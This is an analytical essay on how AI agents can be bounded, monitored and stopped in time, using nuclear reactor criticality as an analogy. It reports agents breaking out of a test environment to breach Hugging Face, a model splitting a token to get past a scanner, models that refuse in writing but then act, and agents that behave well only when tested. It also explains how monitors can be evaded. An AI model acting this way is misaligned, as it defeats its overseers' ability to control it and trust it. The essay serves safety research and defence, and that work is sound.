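Whether people can intervene in time in a nuclear reactor depends on how fast its power can rise, and physicists can calculate a bound on that rate. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. Power rises when each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. The growth rate is roughly the fractional increase per generation divided by the average time between generations, so a longer gap gives operators more time to act.

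Most neutrons appear as soon as an atom splits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates in a training page that generations of these prompt neutrons are about 60 microseconds apart. Around 0.7% of neutrons arrive later, when the fragments of split atoms decay. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook, puts the average generation time of these delayed neutrons at 12.5 seconds. Although they are few, they account for almost all of the average generation time across all neutrons, because 0.7% of 12.5 seconds is nearly 0.09 seconds, which is far longer than 60 microseconds.

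*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on a Canadian reactor design, uses an average time between neutron generations of 0.085 seconds with delayed neutrons and 0.001 seconds without them. If each generation is 0.05% larger than the last, power takes 170 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7 with delayed neutrons and two seconds without them. Operators can adjust a reactor over minutes. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) attributes the controllable rate of power change to the reliance on delayed neutrons.

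Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. If the increase in neutrons per generation reaches about 0.7%, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is prompt critical. The IAEA gives an example with an increase of 1.2%, ignoring delayed neutrons and anything that might slow the reaction. In this example, the number of neutrons multiplies by 7.4 in a hundredth of a second and by nearly 500 million in a tenth of a second. According to *CANDU Fundamentals*, a power surge of this kind blew up the core at Chernobyl.

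Better training would not enable operators to stop such a surge, so the rules limit the reactor itself. US design criteria, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), require limits on the amount and rate of any increase in reactivity, the measure of how far the reaction is from steady. The limits must be tight enough that the accidents designers plan for cannot damage the boundary that holds the coolant or seriously impair cooling. Another criterion, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power reactors (*10 CFR 50 App A*), requires the reactor to be designed so that its own physics counteracts a rapid rise in reactivity.

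In the worked example with the computers, the window shrank smoothly as the agent improved, but in a reactor it collapses at a threshold. This matters to anyone who hopes to approach a bound gradually and turn back when the system starts to feel hard to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the reactor in the AI debate for this reason. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they put the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion at about 0.65%. They stress that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and their team had worked out the rules before building the first reactor.

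The comparison does not establish that AI has a similar threshold. Reactivity is a single quantity that engineers can calculate and measure, whereas an AI system has many capabilities, which interact with one another and with the system's surroundings. Developers therefore have no particular reason to expect a threshold at any given level, but if one exists, they have no equation for locating it.

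### The Goldilocks Zone

Mateusz pictures the bound as a surface in a space with one dimension for each capability. Above a lower surface, a system can deliver a significant part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence. Above a higher one, its combination of capabilities makes it a source of catastrophic risk. He calls the region between them the Goldilocks Zone. His Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities Conjecture is that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay inside this region.

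Such systems would have what he calls "spiked" profiles, strong in some capabilities and weak in others. A system could be far better than any chemist at designing drugs, as long as it could not manipulate people or copy itself onto other computers. This makes the proposal more attractive than a general ceiling on intelligence, which would also limit how well the system could design drugs.

His best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It has removed some obstacles in biological research, and he is surely right that it will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He also points to the uneven abilities of general models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. That evidence quickly became dated, and he doubted how long the unevenness would last.

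A harder case is what he calls a high-risk domain, where the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He says such domains are common, and includes medical research and software engineering for life-critical systems among them. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of users in June 2026, shows the difficulty. By Perez's account, the model was strong at finding and exploiting software flaws and at reasoning about biology and chemistry. These strengths made it valuable to cyber-defenders and drug developers, and dangerous in the wrong hands.

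In a domain like that, the two surfaces may touch, leaving no zone between them. Mateusz's open questions include whether the zone exists and how large it is. AlphaFold shows that some valuable systems are well below the dangerous surface. The conjecture is much stronger, namely that the key benefits of superintelligence are available there too.

Mateusz relies on interruption in something like what he calls an upper shell of the zone, where developers are unsure whether a system is below the bound. He thinks that in most situations a system can probably exceed the bound for safety and still be below the bound for reliable interruption. This gap gives developers what he calls a margin of error.

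For example, suppose developers believe that their agent could at most double its reach every hour, and their operators need two hours to respond. If operators notice the intrusion at 10 machines, they can cope with doubling every 12 minutes, so the developers could have underestimated the agent's speed by a factor of five. If operators notice only at 1,000 machines, they can cope only if doubling takes at least 36 minutes, so the developers can be wrong by a factor of less than two. If developers overestimate how early operators will notice, they therefore have a smaller margin for error about speed.

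Developers who underestimate a system's general ability will probably also underestimate how fast it acts and how well it can hide what it does. Interruption therefore protects well against a small mistake about the upper bound but poorly against a large one, when developers need it most. It also doesn't protect against harm done in a single step, which even an agent far too weak to cause a catastrophe may be able to do.

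A system known to be within its bound doesn't need a stop. For example, the NRC lets nuclear power plants follow a set of limits on stored fuel instead of maintaining a monitoring system that could detect an accidental chain reaction. Among other things, a plant's procedures must prohibit handling or storing more fuel assemblies at once than calculations show to be safe even under the worst feasible conditions.

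The Federal Register (1997) gives the reasoning. The uranium in these assemblies is enriched to no more than 5%, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction without a suitable arrangement and a moderator, a material such as water that slows neutrons. Limiting the number of assemblies out of storage rules out an accidental chain reaction during handling. This bound is reliable enough that no alarm is needed. The design criteria for an operating reactor's controls, by contrast, require a margin for control rods that stick, so its designers must also plan for part of the stopping mechanism to fail.

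Setting an upper bound on an AI agent is much harder than counting fuel assemblies. Developers would have to show that no feasible combination of prompts, tools and surroundings could take the agent past its bound. Until they can, they need to be able to interrupt it, but interruption is less dependable when they don't know whether the agent could exceed the bound.

### Limiting effects instead of capabilities

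A company may not need an upper bound on how capable its agent is if it can limit the effects of the agent's actions. For example, an agent whose payment card has a $500 limit can waste at most $500, however capable it is.

TRIGA research reactors are a physical example of this idea. The IAEA notes that their operators deliberately push them past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power. The reaction grows too fast for a human to stop in time, so the operators rely on fuel designed to weaken the chain reaction as it heats up. This ends the pulse without intervention and limits its effects.

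However, a larger initial push makes the fuel hotter before the feedback can end the pulse, according to a TRIGA safety analysis on the NRC's website. The analysts therefore calculated the largest push that would keep the fuel below its safety limit of 1,100 degrees Celsius. The feedback keeps the fuel below that temperature only because operators also limit the size of the push.

The same is true of an AI agent that can attack its limits. Mateusz says that controls added after training work only if the system lacks the capabilities needed to circumvent them. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be confined to a test environment. A bound on effects still reduces what developers have to establish about capability. For the agent with the payment card, they need to know only that it cannot defeat the bank's controls or obtain another card, rather than everything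 it could do. Developers still need this capability bound, but it is looser and probably easier to check.

### Climbing to a worse first failure

A stop that works may encourage developers to build something more dangerous. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this worry to argue against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent her fall, but it will help her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so it would be better not to give it to her.

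Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure will certainly occur. People should expect a worse outcome the more powerful they expect AI to be when it first fails. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. And nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide safety measures.

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. On that definition, an incident that operators stop after minor damage is not a failure. Developers carry on after such incidents, so the first one that nobody stops in time may involve a much more powerful system.

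Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, though they accept that this would answer the argument. They argue that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as programmers, regulators or the physical devices that shut off power. Safety also requires precision, which destruction does not. Hitting the bullseye of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye more than ten times as hard again. If people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect may match its power to harm on average, but a brief advantage for harm could be enough for a disaster. Operators who use AI to respond faster face the same problem, because they have to be ahead every time.

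The premise that safety measures make an eventual failure worse is true if developers respond to each successful stop by building something stronger. Conitzer proposes a safety valve that would make a sufficiently capable AI shut itself down, but he worries about a response of this kind, in which developers make the valve harder to trigger and carry on. He adds that similar concerns apply to any approach that relies on shutting AI down when people detect something disconcerting.

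An upper bound answers the objection well if developers keep to it. If they will not build above a certain level however well the stop performs, a better stop cannot raise the level at which the first failure happens. The bound may also prevent failures large enough to satisfy the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilisation does not obviously help the instruments become more dangerous over time. A stop on a bounded agent qualifies for the same exemption.

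The proviso is hard to meet because other developers must keep to the bound too. The reader who questioned Mateusz about corrigibility argued that persuading the leading laboratories would not be enough, since many others would soon be able to build powerful AI. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available and widely used, and that it might be possible to change that view. He is hoping that incentives will shift, but a developer who sees an advantage in exceeding the bound could still do so.

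A good record of stopping incidents can lead developers to raise the bound, if they treat the record as evidence that doing so is safe. In the illustration with successive generations, a team that needs half an hour to respond stops the agent in time in each of the first four generations, and may grow more confident each time. The fifth generation leaves the team only 22 minutes, which is too little time to stop the agent.

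## How the bound is set and how it slips

A team that needs half an hour to respond but has only 22 minutes can try to respond faster or slow the agent down. Suppose the team routes the agent's connections through a gateway that allows logins to at most 100 new machines an hour. If operators notice the agent when it has compromised 160 machines, it needs about four more days to reach 10,000.

The cap holds only while every connection passes through the gateway. If the agent copies itself onto a machine outside the network, the copy can attack others at full speed.

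### Limits on what an agent does

Each common limit on an agent's effects controls a different part of the timing condition:

| Limit | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Whether the agent can do harm in a single step, and how much harm follows a halt (m) |
| Cap on the rate of actions | How fast harm grows (g or r) |
| Cap on total spending | Whether financial harm can reach U at all |
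| Delay before irreversible actions | The length of the window |
| Limit on consecutive actions | How much the agent can do before a person looks |

Permissions matter most for harm done in a single step, but they also affect what remains after a halt. An agent that cannot create accounts or schedule jobs leaves less running when operators stop it.

A rate cap makes harm grow at a steady rate at most, instead of exponentially. Operators then don't need to know how fast the agent could spread, which is the number they are least able to estimate. They still have to choose the right quantity to cap. A firm that caps spending at $500 an hour and leaves an agent running from Friday evening to Monday morning can come back to a bill of $32,000. A cap of $500 in total would prevent that, but neither cap stops the agent from emailing a confidential file, because doing so costs nothing.

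When an action does its harm in a single step, delaying it gives people that much time to stop it, provided that someone looks at the request before the delay ends. Holding payments for an hour does little for a firm that reviews them only each morning. The firm would have to hold every payment, including legitimate ones, for more than a day.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes basing regulation on the least familiar of these limits, a cap on consecutive actions. Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few harmless actions in a row are probably still low risk, but nobody can be confident of that for a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that a capable planner has optimised. Osogami would therefore let an agent take T actions in a row only when there is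 enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that reaches the limit would have to consult a human. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

Unlike a safety filter, the proposal does not require anyone to describe in advance the states of the world that precede a global catastrophe, a task much harder than recording an agent's actions.

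Getting the evidence is harder. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into about 10 trillion different sequences of ten, so developers can test only a sample. A limit on the number of actions also doesn't limit time, since an agent might take a thousand actions in a day or in a few minutes. If each action can compromise at most one machine, a thousand actions will compromise fewer than 10,000 machines even if nobody notices anything until the agent stops, but if each can compromise 100, the total could exceed 10,000.

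What counts as one action also matters. Running a program is a single tool call, but the program may do a million things. Osogami says that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check individually. An agent that can run any code it writes would probably fail that test.

### Penalising side effects

Operators impose the limits above from outside. Researchers have also tried to train systems to limit their own effects, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. One approach subtracts a penalty for changing what the system could achieve afterwards:

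score(a) = reward(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here a is an action, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could expect to do at some other goal i after taking it. Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could expect to do after taking no action. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Deleting the only copy of a database would incur a large penalty, because the system could no longer do anything that needed the data. Obtaining an administrator's password would also incur a large penalty, because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses.

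Osogami notes that such measures work only in relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves around a small board. The system has to observe the state of its environment to calculate the penalty, and an agent on the open internet sees very little of that state. Open-ended tasks are also a problem, because an agent that runs a marketing campaign is supposed to change what thousands of people do. A high λ would stop it doing the job, while a low one would permit many side effects that its owner doesn't want. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty.

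### Limits on what a system can do

Developers can also try to limit capability during training. Mateusz suggests that a model for drug research doesn't need to learn about politics or society, knowledge it could use to manipulate people. He also describes a half-serious scheme in which developers train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model translates its output into English, but only if the content is about medical research. If the scientific AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone. The scheme would also lower the detection threshold, because any new Sumerian on the internet would look suspicious.

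For most products, the useful and dangerous skills are much closer together. Mateusz's computer assistant needs "general computer-savviness" but must lack the kind it could use to get around its safety measures. His software engineering agent must be able to write software but unable to plant backdoors deliberately. It is hard to see how a programmer could have the first ability without the second. Developers can realistically withhold only access from such an agent, which is a limit on effects.

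Developers who cannot suppress a capability can still decide in advance what to do when it appears. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", capabilities that would oblige a developer to have strong protections in place and, if necessary, to delay the model until it does. They include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

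For interruption, the natural place for a tripwire is the capability level where the window becomes as short as the response time. None of the six tripwires refers to response times, so a developer could cross none of them and still have an agent that its operators are too slow to stop.

A tripwire also needs a test. Karnofsky observed that developers were mostly using tests far easier than the dangerous task itself, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons. If a model does badly on these, it is probably far from the tripwire, but a good result doesn't show how close it is. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model did well, the developer would have no practical way left to show that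 it lacked the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

A vaguely worded tripwire can fail even when people have measurements. One version of Karnofsky's AI research tripwire is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress compared with 2022–2024. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

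Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A numerical threshold would have settled what the two of them needed to estimate, though it would not have removed the uncertainty.

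### How a bound slips

A bound that was correct when developers set it can become wrong without anyone deciding to abandon it. One reason is that users run a system built around the model that developers tested. Mateusz points out that a model's capabilities can expand when someone adds "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They can also shrink, for example when someone monitors the model's reasoning.

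METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures before they run the main tests. The result therefore applies to the model with that scaffold. A customer who later finds a better scaffold has a more capable system than the one METR measured.

A cap on each agent can also fail when the agent is copied. Fifty copies, each allowed 100 new machines an hour, can together add 5,000 an hour, slightly more than operators who need two hours to respond can tolerate. The cap therefore has to apply to all the copies together. Osogami extends his limit on actions in the same way, by counting the combined actions of agents that work together. A central controller could keep that count, and agents without one could report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that combine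 their work without knowing it.

Many copies also get many attempts. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a dangerous shortcut, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Different companies may be doing those runs, so each could see a reassuringly low rate.

Users can also loosen a bound themselves. Mateusz's computer assistant might start by formatting documents and cleaning up folders, which needs few safeguards, and he says riskier work needs progressively more. But a user may grant new access whenever a job requires it and never withdraw it. The agent then keeps every permission any past job needed, while its safeguards are still the ones meant for formatting documents.

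Growing use puts similar pressure on spending caps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September. Use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, up 105%. A daily cap of $15,000 per researcher, set in September, would have affected fewer than one researcher in ten that month but more than one in ten in October. Managers would then have had to choose between slowing those researchers' work and raising the cap.

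Finally, developers replace the model. If capabilities improve twice as fast, a yearly review has to cover what used to be two years of progress. Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, measured by how long the problem takes people. This matters to operators who rely on reading that reasoning. From data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. They now estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably at 15 to 40 minutes. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

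### Can anyone know that a bound holds?

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter than the human time.

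In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR (2026) had expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the results depend heavily on how analysts treat the data. METR explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It has also estimated that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

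METR added much longer tasks in November, which extends the range it can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the new tasks will soon be too short to measure the limits of the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

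Even an accurate 50% horizon would not be an upper bound. Suppose a model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and on 80% of 24-minute tasks. On the kind of curve METR fits, it would also succeed in about 1% of attempts at tasks that take a person 400 hours. That is too far out to trust the curve, but the rare success may be what matters for safety, especially if the agent can try again.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The differences between fields are larger still. According to METR (2026), horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a limit measured in one field holds in another.

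Some critics think these tests exaggerate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than tasks a computer can mark, and he has good evidence. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

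That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of fully automated research. It is less reassuring about computer attacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Attacks may therefore resemble METR's tasks more closely than ordinary office work does.

A test can also underestimate a model if the scaffold is poor or the model runs out of its allotted computing, so METR checks for both. More worryingly, the model may recognise the test. Osogami warns that an advanced agent might behave harmlessly during testing, or until a date by which it expects to have been deployed. He compares this to how people behave in job interviews. Testing the agent in the real world would avoid some of these problems, but a failure there could cause the damage the test was meant to rule out.

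A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but when a model fails, developers cannot be sure whether it lacks the capability or the testers did not draw it out. Developers can reduce this doubt by trying harder to make the model succeed, as Karnofsky asks evaluators to do, but they cannot remove it.

Outsiders know even less. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors. That reason may well be sound, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that groups like METR get access only at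 the companies' discretion.

Developers can be most confident of a bound that comes from how they built the system. AlphaFold, for example, cannot send emails, so its developers don't need to test whether it could persuade people by email. For a general-purpose agent, a measured capability bound is at best an estimate with a wide margin of error. Operators who use such an estimate should plan for the highest capability within that margin and rely more on limits they can enforce directly, such as rate caps.

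### Tool AI and the demand for agents

A simpler way to bound an AI system's effects would be to let it affect the world only through a person. In 2012, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a tool, like Google Maps. As Mateusz recounts, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. A tool has large effects on the world only when someone knowingly acts on its advice, so those effects generally happen at a human pace.

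Many people objected, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern Branwen. Mateusz groups the main problems into three. Agents are more useful than tools in many areas, so people have an incentive to build them anyway. The definition of a tool is vague enough for people to follow its letter while ignoring its purpose. A sufficiently capable system may also become more like an agent, because acting helps it achieve the goals people give it.

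The first objection looks stronger now than it did in 2012. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, the median was 40%. These are hypothetical answers from people who build agents for a living, but they suggest that an employer would lose a lot by going back to tools that only give advice. The second objection is that an employee may approve every recommendation without reading it, which is easy to imagine in any office. The system then works as an agent, with a short delay for each approval.

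In reply, Mateusz proposes letting systems act, but only within a narrow domain, which should preserve more of the benefit than Karnofsky's proposal did. AlphaFold, Mateusz's example of a valuable narrow system, is weak evidence for bounded agents because it is a tool, and scientists decide what to do with its predictions. It also doesn't show that a company would choose to build narrow systems instead of general ones. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, is among the companies Mateusz describes as uninterested in making AI safe by keeping it bounded.

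## How harm is noticed, and how long that takes

Developers who cannot be sure that an agent stays within its bound need to notice quickly when it does harm. Suppose one of a company's forty agents emails a list of customers' addresses to the wrong client. The mail server logs the message, but nobody notices the mistake until a week later, when a customer complains that a stranger knows where she lives. An engineer then takes two more days to work out which agent sent the list.

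The company recorded the action immediately, learned of the effect after a week and identified the agent after nine days. It could have known any one of these without the others. Knight Capital's staff, for example, saw the effect at once but could not quickly find its source.

### From a log entry to a person

Signs of harm can reach people through the channels below, most of which Anthropic (2025) lists in a pilot report on the risks from its own models. The delays are rough estimates.

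| Channel | What it shows | When it reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on each action | What the agent is about to do | Before the action runs |
| Review of code before it merges | A change to shared code | Before anyone uses the code |
| Security monitoring | Unusual logins, connections and permissions | Minutes later, if someone is on call |
| Later review of transcripts | The agent's reasoning and actions in order | Hours to months later |
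| Staff who use the agent | Anything that looks odd to them | Whenever they happen to look |
| Reports from outside users and victims | Usually the effect | Often after the harm |

The early channels mostly show actions, which someone has to interpret, and an agent's own words are a poor guide. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that refused a malicious request in writing but later began to act on it, often starting with steps like inspecting files. A monitor that read only the refusal would have missed the later actions.

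An early signal also has to reach someone who understands it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal team saw in late May 2026 that an agent was using an improvised message board. In early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

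Harm keeps growing while a signal waits for someone to read it. Write h for the harm done when the first signal appears, g for the growth rate and D for the detection delay, the time from that signal until a person notices. Then

V = h × e^(g × D)

Putting this into the earlier timing condition gives

D + R ≤ ln(U/h) / g

An hour's delay in noticing therefore costs exactly as much as an hour's delay in responding.

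### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Nobody can read a million log entries a day, so operators rely on automated monitors. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because harmful actions are so rare, even this accurate monitor will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

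If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking about 1,000 alarms a day takes 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. A team of five would fall behind by about 530 alarms a day. After five days, a new alarm would wait more than five days for review.

If only 1% of alarms are real, a reviewer could dismiss every alarm unread and be right 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives. Those flags concerned flawed training environments rather than harmful actions, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

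A stricter alarm would reduce false alarms but allow more harm before a person is alerted. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 agents working at a steady pace, and the monitor alerts a person only when it flags the same agent three times within one clock hour. If false flags occur independently, false alarms drop from 1,000 a day to about two a week. But if each harmful action compromises one machine, the agent will have compromised at least three machines, instead of one, before the monitor alerts anyone.

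If reviewers could read every alarm at once, the stricter rule would triple V. In practice, alarms wait in a queue, so the rule may still be worthwhile. When harm doubles every two hours, a day's wait multiplies it by about 4,000, which is far worse than tripling it.

Waiting for three flags before raising an alarm is a bad trade for harm done in a single step, because the second and third flags may never come. An agent that takes only two harmful actions an hour would also usually avoid setting off the alarm. False flags are unlikely to be independent in practice, since an agent doing unusual but legitimate work will probably trigger the monitor repeatedly.

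### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. The model wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

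OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions low in severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to give a warning before an agent takes a harmful step. They had Claude Sonnet attempt 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, which produced 357 runs averaging about eight steps. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They combined these into five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, an agent that has read passwords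 is at elevated risk, and it commits a violation if it then makes an irreversible network request.

A Markov chain fitted to 285 of the runs estimates how likely an agent is to move from each risk level to each of the others, with separate estimates for four kinds of task. It assumes that the next level depends only on the current one. The monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold.

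On the other 72 runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. When shown the last three actions, it caught 22 violations and wrongly flagged 16 safe runs.

The monitor's headline figures don't establish that following the agent's steps helps to tell harmful runs from safe ones, because a rule that ignores those steps would do about as well. Across the full set, the agent committed a violation in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs that involved system administration or debugging. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would therefore catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs.

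Some of the violations may not be real either. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their system detects when an agent has sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed that data from the email first. Violations also occurred in more than half of the runs. If only 10 runs in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones.

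If each step takes five seconds, even a perfect warning 3.7 steps ahead comes less than 20 seconds before the violation. A person would struggle to open the alert in that time, let alone understand it, so the monitor would have to pause the agent automatically. The person could then take much longer to decide what to do, provided that nothing the agent had started was still running.

Monitors are fast enough to trigger an automatic pause. The *SafetyDrift* monitor usually needs well under a millisecond per step, and even the language-model judge needed only about 0.6 seconds. Anthropic now halts tasks automatically in its own tests. When its classifier detects an attempt to probe aggressively or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. However, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI has kept tuning its session monitor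 to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### What developers monitor, and how quickly

Even a good monitor can't catch harm where nobody runs it. Before the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research workloads, such as the evaluation its agents escaped from. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, it found incidents dating back to April.

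Reviewing only a sample of transcripts, like setting a strict alarm, means that more harm is likely to occur before anyone notices it. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of seeing any particular harmful one. The agents would have to produce seven harmful transcripts before the company was more likely than not to see at least one, and 22 before the chance reached 90%. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring common misbehaviour, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster.

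Coverage can also lapse without anyone noticing, because a broken monitor raises no alerts, just like a working one that has found nothing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on that document, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Developers can guard against such lapses by regularly testing monitors with staged violations. OpenAI is adding automated probes to check whether its controls work.

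Both companies have extended their monitoring coverage. OpenAI aims to monitor reasoning in every workload where a model has tools. Anthropic has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Offline monitoring examines records afterwards, so it can detect harm too late even when its coverage is broad.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. If the teams it pages cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take their full time, the pause begins an hour after detection, and harm that doubles every six minutes would by then have grown about a thousandfold. OpenAI has concluded that safeguards must operate "at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

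OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying the incident, so detecting this attack would be weak evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one equally early.

### Finding out which system did it

A company that notices harm may still not know which agent to stop. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* covers the launch of a "kill switch" that can terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part was "knowing which one to stop, in time".

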